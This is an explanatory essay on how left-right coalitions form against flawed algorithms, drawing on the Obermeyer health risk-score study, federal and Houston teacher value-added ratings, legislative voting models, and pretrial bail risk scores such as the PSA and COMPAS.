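# How political opponents come to attack the same flaws in algorithms and AI, and what that means for testing requirements

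## Three technical flaws and how political opponents come to share a complaint

Governments and companies make or guide decisions about people using algorithms, procedures that turn a person's records into a score, a ranking or a decision. School districts have used them to rate teachers, judges consult them before deciding whom to jail until trial, and social media companies use them to choose what each user sees. Most use a statistical model, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now write text and software are far larger models. American lawmakers have argued for several years over whether the law should require developers to test these systems.

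Conservatives and progressives who disagree about schools, policing or the size of government have sometimes attacked the same algorithm for the same technical reason. Some of these alliances stopped a program and then broke up, while others wrote a law. Anyone who wants to know which AI testing requirements will last needs to tell these two kinds of alliance apart, which takes some terms from statistics and political science.

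### What can be wrong with a model

A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that developers build a model to predict or maximize in place of what people care about. For example, arrests stand in for crimes because police record arrests and nobody records every crime.

A well-documented case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs. These programs give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing attention and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically picked out patients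 above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The developers had left race out of the tool's inputs, but Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients with the same score had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the gap to its source because they had the tool's inputs, objective and scores. The tool predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals read the result as a prediction of how much care the patient would need. Cost and need differ when some people get less care than others for the same illness. At an equal number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical spending per year than White patients. Plausible reasons include poverty, distance from clinics, mistrust of doctors and discrimination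 by them.

The tool worked well when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores only against spending would have found almost no racial gap and missed the large gap in illness. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the gap's effect on enrollment by swapping healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

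Nobody had to act in bad faith for this to happen. Spending data is readily available from insurance claims and tracks illness fairly closely, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Researchers now treat the case as a standard example of *label bias*, where the label is the quantity a model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisited the case to study which patient characteristics such a model should use. A method tested in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) needed only 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of several candidate labels. A competent tester can therefore find a bad proxy, given the right data.

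The necessary data do not always exist. An *unobserved outcome* is a result that nobody records because the decision prevented it, such as whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Lending has the same problem. Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants, refuses 40, and sees 54 of the other 60 repay. The bank knows its error rate among the people it accepted, but not how many of the 40 it refused would have repaid, so the share of all 100 who would have repaid could be anything from 54% to 94%. Another year of the same practice does not narrow that range, because each refusal adds another unknown. This gap is also politically convenient, because one critic can assume that the hidden mistakes are good borrowers turned away, another can assume that the bank is still too generous, and the bank's records cannot disprove either claim.

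An *opaque model* is one whose workings the people it affects cannot check, because it is secret or too complex. A court order can end the secrecy by forcing disclosure, but disclosure does little about complexity, since most readers would learn nothing from the billions of numerical settings in a large AI model. Outsiders can still test an opaque system. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a common design, applied to online medical advice, in which the tester submits two patient profiles that differ only in the patient's name, which suggests a different ethnic group in each, and compares the recommendations. Such an audit can show that a disparity exists, but it is much worse at explaining why, and without an explanation, people can only guess how to fix it. If Obermeyer and colleagues had seen only the health tool's scores, they could have measured the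 racial gap but only guessed that the cost target caused it.

### Why a finding does not choose a remedy

Agreement on what is wrong with an algorithm does not settle how to fix it. The health case is a good example because the account of what went wrong was unusually complete.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients under the total-cost model, 21.0% under the avoidable-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model, but only 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. All three targets are defensible. A hospital manager whose program exists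 to save money and a physician who wants to reach the sickest patients can agree on all these numbers and still want different models.

Critics might not want a model at all. One popular remedy is to return the decision to people. The hospital's doctors already had some discretion, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and selecting the sickest among them would have produced 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little, but they could see the score, so the comparison cannot show how they would have chosen without it. Kusner and Loftus suggest that some systems need changes that better prediction cannot provide. They argue, for example, that a more accurate model for predictive policing would not resolve many of the ethical objections to it.

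The health case ended in a repair. The manufacturer reran the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The repair required a willing company and researchers who wanted to keep the tool. A critic who thought no private firm should rank patients would have read the same study as grounds for abolishing it.

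Shared criticism of an algorithm can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement. Four questions bring it out, and the cases that follow all get the same four:

1. Did both sides name the same flaw? "The algorithm is biased" can mean a bad proxy target to one speaker and secrecy to another.
2. Did they rely on the same evidence? Two groups that cite the same audit will tend to move together if someone overturns it. Two groups with separate grievances need not.
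3. Did they want the same remedy? Repairing a model, publishing it, letting an official overrule it and banning it are different laws.
4. Who would have held the resulting power? Every remedy puts someone in charge, whether a regulator, a court, a company or a parent, and opponents who agree on everything else often part here.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

A "no" to the first two questions does not rule out agreement, because people can support the same concrete rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstraction such as freedom of speech or equality under the law but disagree about what it requires. Abstract agreements help people write a constitution, and concrete ones,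 on particular doctrines and practices, let them live under it. For algorithms, concrete agreements are the ones to look for, because people can agree that "AI should be fair" without committing to anything.

Two AI policy researchers applied the idea to their own field in 2021. They saw a community that seemed split between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about far more capable systems in the future. They proposed that the two camps back the same policies without settling their underlying disagreement, if it has no prospect of a quick resolution and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples was norms for publishing AI research. One camp might want caution because criminals could use a new language model for disinformation, and the other because it fears the open release of much more advanced systems later, but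 both could support the same rule.

They cited history in support. Scientists who united against missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited them, while nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence over policy. A few chosen episodes make the idea plausible but don't test it. The two researchers also acknowledged that such an agreement can fail. Because nobody has worked out where it ends, it may break without warning when a new question comes up. A badly drafted agreement may also settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development" instead of something like a certification scheme with named tests, so that the parties give up their argument and get no policy in return. The two camps they wrote about at least shared the broad aim of making AI beneficial. Political opponents may not share even that, so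 they depend more on agreeing to a concrete rule.

Everyone in Sunstein's account acts on principle, but the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance in which one partner acts for money. Yandle joined a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations and expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get them removed. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, favored the laws because they shut down legal competition for a day. Regulators were also content because a flat ban is easy to administer.

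Yandle generalized the story in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that durable social rules emerge when both kinds of supporter demand them. The moral campaigners justify the rules publicly and monitor enforcement, while the commercial interests supply money and care mainly about the details. A bootlegger, for example, would back a ban on Sunday sales but never on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is a 1977 change to American clean air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gas, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, because it took away the advantage of cleaner coal from the West.

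The theory is useful for AI testing laws, where a large developer may be able to afford an expensive test more easily than a small competitor can. Yandle illustrated it with cases that fit, and remarked that such pairs turn up everywhere once one knows the theory. That is a warning sign, because nearly every regulation benefits some business, so one must also check whether the business helped to shape the details. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory by a government economist, concludes that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A rule may therefore need new moral supporters to survive a change of government.

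### When both ends vote no

In legislatures, the most conservative and most progressive members sometimes vote together against everyone in between. Under the usual model of voting this should not happen, as a small example shows.

In a simple example, policy lies on a line from 0 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right). The law is now at 8, and a bill would move it to 4. Five legislators each vote for whichever of the two is nearer to their own position.

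| Legislator's position | Distance to the bill (4) | Distance to current law (8) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | No |

The bill passes, three to two. The legislator at 0 may find it feeble but still prefers 4 to 8. In general, a legislator at $x$ prefers a bill at $b$ to a status quo at $q$ when $(x-b)^2 < (x-q)^2$, and for a bill to the left of the status quo this simplifies to

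$$x < \frac{b+q}{2}.$$

That is a single cut point, here 6. Everyone to its left votes yes and everyone to its right votes no, so the two ends can never vote together against the middle.

When they are, something besides distance on this line is affecting the vote, possibly a second issue. Suppose the bill also gives a federal agency wide new powers, which the legislators at both ends distrust and the other three do not mind. If the distrust counts for 5 extra units of distance, the legislator at 0 now compares 9 with 8 and votes no, and the bill fails. The effect would be the same if voters rewarded legislators for refusing to compromise.

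The other possibility is that the legislators hope for a better bill later. Say the legislator at 0 believes that defeat today will lead, with probability $p$, to a new bill at 1, and otherwise leave the law at 8. The expected result of defeat is then $8 - 7p$, which that legislator prefers to 4 if $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. The legislator at 10 should vote no only if $p$ is below 4/7. If both vote no only because of this hope, they disagree about whether $p$ is above or below 4/7, and at least one of them is wrong.

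Political scientists usually estimate legislators' ideology with models that assume the single cut point, or more precisely that support for any given bill only rises or only falls as one moves along the line. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, dropped that assumption. They borrowed a model from survey research, where a person can disagree with a moderate statement from either side. It splits each observed "no" into two hidden ones, a no from the left and a no from the right, and adds their probabilities. For a yes-or-no vote, with $d$ the legislator's position minus the bill's, the chance of a yes is

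$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{-\alpha\tau}\left(e^{\alpha d} + e^{2\alpha d}\right)}{1 + e^{3\alpha d} + e^{-\alpha\tau}\left(e^{\alpha d} + e^{2\alpha d}\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly ideology drives the vote and $\tau$ sets how far support extends around the bill. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = -1$, a legislator exactly at the bill's position votes yes 73% of the time, and one 3 units away on either side votes yes 12% of the time. When a vote does divide left from right, the model places the second bend beyond the last legislator and gives nearly the same answer as the standard model.

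The 2020 working version of the study describes a February 2019 vote in which the House passed a spending bill, 300 to 128, to avert a government shutdown. Conservative Republicans voted no because the bill did not fund a border wall. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats, a group nicknamed "the Squad", voted no because it did too little to cut immigration detention. After enough votes like this, a standard scoring method placed Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative Democrats in the chamber. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model, applied to 472 House votes, placed the four at the far left, consistent with their public statements. Across the whole House, the model was only slightly more accurate than the standard method, classifying 95.3% of votes correctly against 95.2%. For the Squad on final-passage votes, the gain was large, 95.5% against 88.8%. Such votes were common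 in the House, though still a minority.

The pattern appears in about a quarter of the 203 divided Supreme Court cases studied, which date from 2010 to 2016. Justices can write their own opinions, so they are never limited to choosing between two options. In *Comptroller v. Wynne* (2015), a centrist majority struck down a Maryland tax under a doctrine that limits how states may burden interstate commerce. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they thought the doctrine did not exist, while Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan accepted the doctrine but dissented because they thought the majority had applied it too strictly.

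Duck-Mayr and Montgomery also tested whether the two ends secretly agree about something. They simulated votes that involved a genuine second issue, and their model did not classify these as ends-against-the-middle voting. In the real votes they examined more closely, they found almost no sign of a lasting policy consensus between the wings of the two parties, though they accept that the wings agree on particular votes. By default, a left-right alliance against an algorithm should likewise be assumed to have opposite motives until there is evidence of a shared one. That evidence can come from statements, amendments and rival bills, but not from a roll call, because a no vote looks the same whatever prompted it.

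### Blocking and enacting

A *blocking coalition* is a group of opponents who agree on stopping a measure but not on what should replace it. An *enacting coalition* agrees on a measure closely enough to pass it. Blocking is easier because it requires no drafting, budget or decision about who will enforce the rules, and the members can keep their other disagreements.

In the example, the legislators at 0 and 10 can defeat the bill together. If they care only about the line, they cannot agree on a replacement for the current law, because moving it from 8 toward 0 takes it further from the legislator at 10, and moving it toward 10 takes it further from the legislator at 0. They can agree on one when the second issue is included. Suppose the distrusted agency already has its powers. A bill that removes those powers and leaves the law at 8 makes both legislators better off, and it needs only one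 more vote from the three legislators who are indifferent.

A technical flaw can play the same role as the agency. If a score measures the wrong thing and harms both ends of the political spectrum, both gain from a law that retires it, and their alliance is real even if they share nothing else. The difficulty comes when the drafters have to decide what schools, courts or hospitals will use instead, because that choice gives the bill a position on the spectrum again.

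## Teacher ratings from test scores, 2009 to 2019

When Congress changed federal policy on rating teachers, it avoided that choice by leaving it to the states. Until December 2015, federal policy pressed states to rate teachers partly by how much their students' test scores rose. Teachers' unions and small-government conservatives both wanted to end that pressure, though they had complained about different things. Congress voted by wide margins to end it and let each state decide how to judge its teachers. The annual tests that produced the scores remained.

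### How a test score becomes a teacher rating

Ranking teachers by their students' raw scores would mostly reward those who teach children who already do well. A *value-added model* tries to correct for this by comparing each student with a prediction. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, set out a version close to the ones that school districts use. Without a refinement that lets teachers get better or worse over time, it is

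$$A_{it} = \beta X_{it} + \mu_j + \theta_c + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $A_{it}$ is the test score of student $i$ in year $t$, and $X_{it}$ is what the district already knows about the student, especially earlier test scores. $\mu_j$ is the effect of teacher $j$. $\theta_c$ covers anything else that affected the whole class, such as a dog barking outside on test day, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers factors particular to the student.

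The analyst first estimates $\beta$ from past data and predicts every student's score. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score gives a surprise. On a scale where the standard deviation across students is 1, a student whom the model expected to score 0.30 and who scored 0.50 has a surprise of 0.20. The analyst then averages the surprises in a class and credits the teacher with part of the average. The rest is probably luck. For one class of $n$ students, the share to credit is the *reliability*,

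$$r = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the matching term above.

Suppose a class has 25 students, the unexplained variation among students is 0.5, the spread of true teacher effects is 0.15, and there are no class-wide shocks. The teacher term is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and the noise term is $0.5^2/25 = 0.01$, so the reliability is $0.0225/0.0325$, or about 0.69. A teacher whose class beat its predictions by 0.20 gets credit for 0.14. Three years of such classes would raise the reliability to 0.87.

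Real classes are noisier than the example. For elementary school math, Chetty and colleagues measured a one-year reliability of 0.43. Adding a class-wide shock with a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly as large as the spread among teachers, would lower the example's reliability to that level. If scores follow a bell curve, a year-to-year correlation of 0.43 means that about 36% of the teachers who score above average one year will score below average the next. Close, Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, who oppose using the scores for dismissals, give a range of 25% to 50% for such reversals in *State-Level Assessments and Teacher Evaluation Systems* (2018).

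### The dispute over bias

More years of data reduce noise in the ratings but do not remove bias, which can arise because principals do not assign students at random. If one teacher gets the most disruptive children every year, and the children's earlier scores do not fully reflect how hard they are to teach, the model will rate that teacher too low every year.

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what students learned in fourth grade. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein used this fact to test three common models for rating teachers from test scores. On North Carolina data, each model showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Schools were evidently sorting students in ways that the models did not account for.

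Chetty and colleagues found the same sorting in a large city district but concluded that it did little harm to the ratings. Their main evidence came from teachers who changed schools or grades. When a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves, the model forecasts how much lower the next group of fourth graders will score. If the rating had merely reflected favorable students, the drop would be smaller than forecast. In data on about 2.5 million children, the changes fell short of the forecasts by 2.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with an upper limit of 9.1%. Controlling for students' earlier test scores removed most of the bias, which was above 40% in models without them.

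Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the exercise in North Carolina and got almost the same result. In a further check, however, Rothstein found that when better-rated teachers arrived, their incoming students had already scored higher the year before, which the new teachers could not have caused. After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated the bias at about 15%. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in their reply, also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, called the pattern an artifact of using earlier scores to compute the ratings, and reproduced it in simulated data that contained no sorting problem. Rothstein had found a similar pattern using only students' demographic characteristics, and took this as proof that the artifact could not be the whole explanation.

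The economists never agreed, but their disagreement is fairly small for teachers on average. It matters more for an individual teacher who specializes in advanced or struggling students, because a model's forecasts can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the same teachers every year.

Whether test scores are a good proxy is a separate question, because parents and school boards care about how children's lives turn out, while the tests measure some reading and math. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2013), by the same three economists, linked the school records to tax returns and followed about a million children into adulthood. One year with a teacher one standard deviation better on value-added raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3% and college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would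 add about $250,000 to the combined lifetime income of the students in each classroom, or $185,000 if the district had to identify the teacher from three years of noisy scores.

This evidence helped the supporters' case more than any other, because it suggested that the proxy tracked something people value. After adding controls, Rothstein found long-run effects that were 33% to 80% smaller, depending on the outcome, and doubted that the data could support a strong conclusion. Chetty and colleagues said their own results would justify rating teachers this way only if the scores stayed about as informative once jobs depended on them.

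The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) raised the same worry, noting that studies linking the scores to later results came from districts where little depended on the scores. It warned that the scores have large standard errors, that rankings can change with the model or the test, and that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. Those percentages describe how much of the difference among students comes from differences among teachers, and the association said they did not mean that teachers have little effect.

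The association also said that it neither promoted nor condemned particular uses of the models. Opponents still cited its statement as a rejection of the whole method, a reading that the Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes. *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014), from SAS, the software company behind a leading commercial model, said that the company already followed most of the recommendations. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) responded to the point about unstable rankings by saying that models that control flexibly for earlier scores usually agree closely, with correlations above 0.90. In November 2015, the American Educational Research Association's *AERA Issues Statement on the Use of Value-Added Models* went further than the statisticians and cautioned against using the scores for high-stakes decisions about educators.

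### How Congress came to end the federal role

Federal testing began with broad support. The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, made states test students every year in grades 3 through 8 and publish the results separately for groups such as racial minorities and poor children. Hess and Eden's *The Long Path to ESSA* describes an alliance of civil rights groups on the left and business on the right that wanted a strong federal role in helping disadvantaged students. Before the law, many states had published only averages, and some had not tested their weakest students at all. The law also set a goal of proficiency for every student by 2014, which no state could meet, and penalized schools that fell behind.

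These penalties fell on schools. The focus moved to individual teachers in 2009, when the report *The Widget Effect* found that principals were rating 99% of teachers satisfactory. Later that year the Obama administration opened Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition for grants. Its scoring rules favored states that used student results to evaluate teachers and used the evaluations in personnel decisions (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023, *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*). From 2011 the administration also offered states waivers from the No Child Left Behind penalties if they committed to rating teachers this way. As 2014 approached and more schools faced penalties, most states accepted. Loewus (2017) reports in *Are States Changing Course on Teacher Evaluation?* that the number of states using student growth in their ratings rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015.

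The two national teachers' unions filed more than a dozen lawsuits over evaluation systems between 2011 and 2015. One of them, the American Federation of Teachers, briefly campaigned against value-added models (VAM) under the slogan "VAM is a sham." Conservatives objected that the administration was making law by waiver. Lamar Alexander, the Republican chairman of the Senate education committee, accused the Education Department of turning itself into a "national school board." Many conservative activists were less angry about teacher ratings than about the Common Core, a set of shared academic standards they nicknamed "Obamacore."

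In July 2015 the Senate passed a first version of a replacement law, 81 to 17. Education Next's *Behind the Headline* (2015) relays the news site Vox's account of how the unions and the Republicans came to be on the same side, opposite the administration and national civil rights groups. The final bill, the Every Student Succeeds Act, passed the House 359 to 64 on December 2 and the Senate 85 to 12 on December 9. President Obama signed it the next day, though it undid one of his administration's main education policies.

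Burke (2015), in *Christmas Comes Early for Teachers Unions and Obama Administration*, points out that every Democrat who voted supported the bill. The opposition therefore came from Republicans, many of whom thought the bill left too much power in Washington. On this vote, the left sided with the center instead of joining the right in opposition.

### One law and two complaints

The unions and the conservatives objected to different flaws. The unions considered the measure unreliable, narrow and damaging to teaching, and they would have had as much reason to fight it if a state legislature had freely adopted it. The conservatives objected mostly to Washington imposing it, and Alexander would still have objected if the score had been flawless.

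The unions and the conservatives also didn't share much evidence. The unions and their allies used statistical criticism, including the American Statistical Association's statement. Conservatives appealed to the text of the statute and to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Even if Chetty and colleagues had won their argument with Rothstein outright, conservatives would have had no reason to change their minds.

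Both groups wanted to end the federal requirement first, but they wanted different things after that. Burke, who directed education policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted federal money to follow poor students to a school of their choice and wanted states to be able to leave the law altogether. An amendment to let states leave failed, with 195 votes in the House and 44 in the Senate, about 80% of the Republicans in Congress. The unions next wanted to rewrite state evaluation rules. In *ESSA Loosens Reins on Teacher Evaluations, Qualifications* (Sawchuk, 2016), Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that repeal was not enough and that writing better policy would in some ways be harder.

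The answer to the fourth question, who would get the power, held the alliance together. The law gave that power to states and school districts, where both partners expected to do well. Conservatives preferred local government on principle. The unions, as Sawchuk notes, were far stronger in state legislatures than in Congress, and state officials had been telling them for years that the federal government left no room to negotiate. The bill resembled the one in the voting example that strips a distrusted agency of its powers and leaves everything else unchanged. A blocking coalition could pass a law because the law did not have to define a good teacher rating.

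Civil rights groups had more to fear from the transfer. Brookings' *ESEA reauthorization continues a long federal retreat from American classrooms* describes them as wary because state and local control had often hindered efforts to narrow gaps, though they called the law an improvement. The law kept the provisions they cared about most, which required states to test every year in grades 3 through 8 and once in high school, test at least 95% of students, and publish results by group. Burke lists these requirements as defects. The law dropped the universal proficiency goal and the requirement to tie teacher ratings to test scores. The education specialist Thomas Toch, whom Longman quotes in the *Washington Monthly*, says the law also made it virtually impossible for a future education secretary even to offer incentives for measuring teachers' performance.

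### Secret formulas in Houston

A law that only removed federal pressure did not help teachers whose own district had chosen the ratings. Houston's school district began adopting them in 2010, before the waivers existed. It bought scores from SAS, and from 2012 to 2014 student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The local union and several teachers sued in 2014.

The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether they met it. Between 2011 and 2014, the share of these teachers who left each year rose from 20.3% to 25.0%. To rate teachers, the district divided each teacher's score by its standard error and sorted the results into five bands. Results from −1 to 1 went in the middle band, and results below −2 went in the bottom band. Luck alone would move an average teacher out of the middle band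 about one year in three and into the bottom band about one year in 44. In the class of 25 above, the standard error is 0.1. If that figure left out class-wide shocks of the size estimated earlier, an average teacher would land in the bottom band closer to one year in eight.

Teachers could not check their scores. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* of May 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, and that the district neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score. Rothstein, the teachers' expert, also tried and failed, despite having much better access to the code. The district also admitted that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct a score after finding a mistake in it.

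The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a public employer to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the employee to show an error. The court held that the evidence amply supported the teachers' claim that Houston had not done so. For this claim, it defined accuracy narrowly, as a correct calculation by the vendor's own method. Experts testified on the separate question of whether the scores captured good teaching. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, lists Rothstein and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley on the teachers' side and John Friedman, one of the three economists behind the earnings study, on the district's. The procedural claim rested on the model's opacity and did not depend on which experts were right about bias.

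The ruling denied only part of the district's motion to end the case, and the two sides settled that October. By then the district had already dropped its SAS contract. The American Federation of Teachers reports in *Federal Suit Settlement* that Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores, and paid $237,000 toward legal costs. The union's local president expected this to end the practice, since no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. But a district with an open formula could in principle resume the practice. A remedy for secrecy doesn't change what the formula measures, so it offers only a delay to critics who object to judging teachers by tests at all.

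### What the states kept

After the federal requirement ended, states began to retreat from the ratings, but most did not go very far. THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* gives counts for 2015 and 2019 from the National Council on Teacher Quality, a group that favors the ratings. The 2009 figure comes from the same group, as reported by Loewus.

| Year | States whose ratings had to include student growth | States whose ratings used state test data |
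|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 15 | not reported |
| 2015 | 43 | 37 |
| 2019 | 34 | 26 |

Ten states and the District of Columbia dropped the growth requirement between 2015 and 2019, while Alabama and Texas adopted one. The 2019 total was still nearly four-fifths of the 2015 total, without any federal demand. Requirements survived partly through inertia, since states had spent years building the systems and most needed new legislation or regulations to rewrite them. Governors in Arizona, Maine and New Mexico also vetoed bills to remove or weaken the test component, although Maine and New Mexico had both dropped the growth requirement by 2019.

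Some states retreated gradually. New Mexico, which had the toughest system in the country, cut the weight of student growth from 50% to 35% before it dropped the requirement. North Carolina also dropped the requirement but kept computing value-added scores, which it planned to use to train teachers rather than to make high-stakes decisions. Close and colleagues surveyed state education departments and read 51 state plans, including the District of Columbia's. They found that the share of states using or encouraging a statewide value-added or similar growth model fell from 42% in 2014 to 30% in 2018. In 31 of the plans, states described using the data for feedback.

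Close and colleagues found that states mostly kept the tests they had before 2015. Testing had defenders who cared about it for reasons unrelated to teacher ratings, and it had several uses, including comparing schools and exposing gaps between groups. Federally required teacher ratings served only one purpose, and teachers had organized against them.

Even the surviving duties depend on who enforces them. In June 2026, Education Week reported that the Trump administration had granted Indiana the broadest waiver yet from federal rules on school accountability and funding. The Education Department had also suspended its comprehensive reviews of how states carry out the 2015 law.

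### Whether the ratings helped students

Most of this retreat came before anyone had estimated the ratings' effect nationally. Because 44 states adopted their reforms in different years, Bleiberg and colleagues could estimate it by comparing test scores from 2009 to 2018 in districts whose states had already changed their systems with scores in districts whose states had not yet done so or never did. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain larger than 0.015 standard deviations in math or 0.009 in English. High school graduation and college enrollment did not improve either. A later version of the study has slightly looser limits, of 0.017 standard deviations and 1.2 percentage points, and reaches the same conclusion.

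Some states differed from the average. The Hechinger Report, in an article on an early version of the study, reported that the reforms worked very well in about six states and that about six others had losses. A separate program financed by the Gates Foundation spent $575 million on better teacher evaluation in three large school districts and four charter school organizations, and student results there were largely unchanged after five years.

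Supporters of the ratings can reasonably reply that few places carried out the policy they had proposed. The estimated gain of $250,000 per classroom was based on districts replacing the bottom 5% of teachers. Nationally, the new systems rated fewer than 1% unsatisfactory, and dismissals for poor performance remained rare. The finding of no effect is therefore better evidence about the state laws than about the value-added scores. A speaker quoted in American Statistical Association (2015) material on a panel discussion argued that the scores should be judged against the other available ways of evaluating teachers. The main alternative was classroom visits by principals, who had rated 99% of teachers satisfactory. Toch objected to the 2015 law because he feared that, without outside expectations, schools would go back to expecting less of poor and minority children.

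The supporters' best example is Washington, D.C., whose IMPACT system used expert teachers as observers, gave test-based measures substantial weight, paid large bonuses and dismissed a meaningful number of low-rated teachers. Several studies found that teachers there improved and that better ones replaced some of those who left. Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that states whose laws required more such features did better than other states. Legislatures could require annual ratings, several categories and a role for test scores, but in most places principals' observations still made up most of the final rating, and principals almost never gave a teacher a low rating.

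## Risk scores for bail, 2014 to 2026

School principals kept most of their control over teacher ratings even where a law required a statistical score, and judges have similar freedom over bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home until trial, goes home under supervision, or must put up money first. Defendants who cannot raise the money either pay a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee to guarantee it or stay in jail. Reformers wanted to replace the money with an estimate of risk. New Jersey passed a law to do this in 2014. California passed one in 2018, but voters rejected it in 2020 after bail companies, sheriffs and Human Rights Watch urged them to.

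### How a pretrial score works

The arithmetic behind a risk score can be very simple. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) describes a widely used tool of the same name (PSA). The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to give separate scores for missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime.

The score for missing court uses four of the nine facts. A pending charge adds 1 point and any earlier conviction adds 1. One missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 points, two or more add 4, and an older one adds 1. A conversion table turns the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. A defense lawyer can check the result by hand. For example, someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing has a total of 4 and a score of 4. A second recent missed hearing would raise the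 total to 6 and the score to 5.

*How the PSA Works*, from the same organization, recommends that each place draw up its own table for turning scores into conditions of release, so two counties can treat identical scores differently. Human Rights Watch (2020) objected to this freedom in particular, because whoever controls the tool can change the thresholds to jail as many people as they want.

All three flaws in models appear in pretrial scoring. The scores use new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who commit a new crime never enter the data. Arrests also depend on where police look. Missing a hearing is also a poor proxy for fleeing, because people miss court for many reasons.

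Some formulas are also secret. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe. According to *Psychological AI*, it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and outsiders don't know how it combines them. Courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, although it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. According to the AI Incident Database, Northpointe did disclose some of the subjects its 137 questions cover, such as education and employment, but declined to share its calculations.

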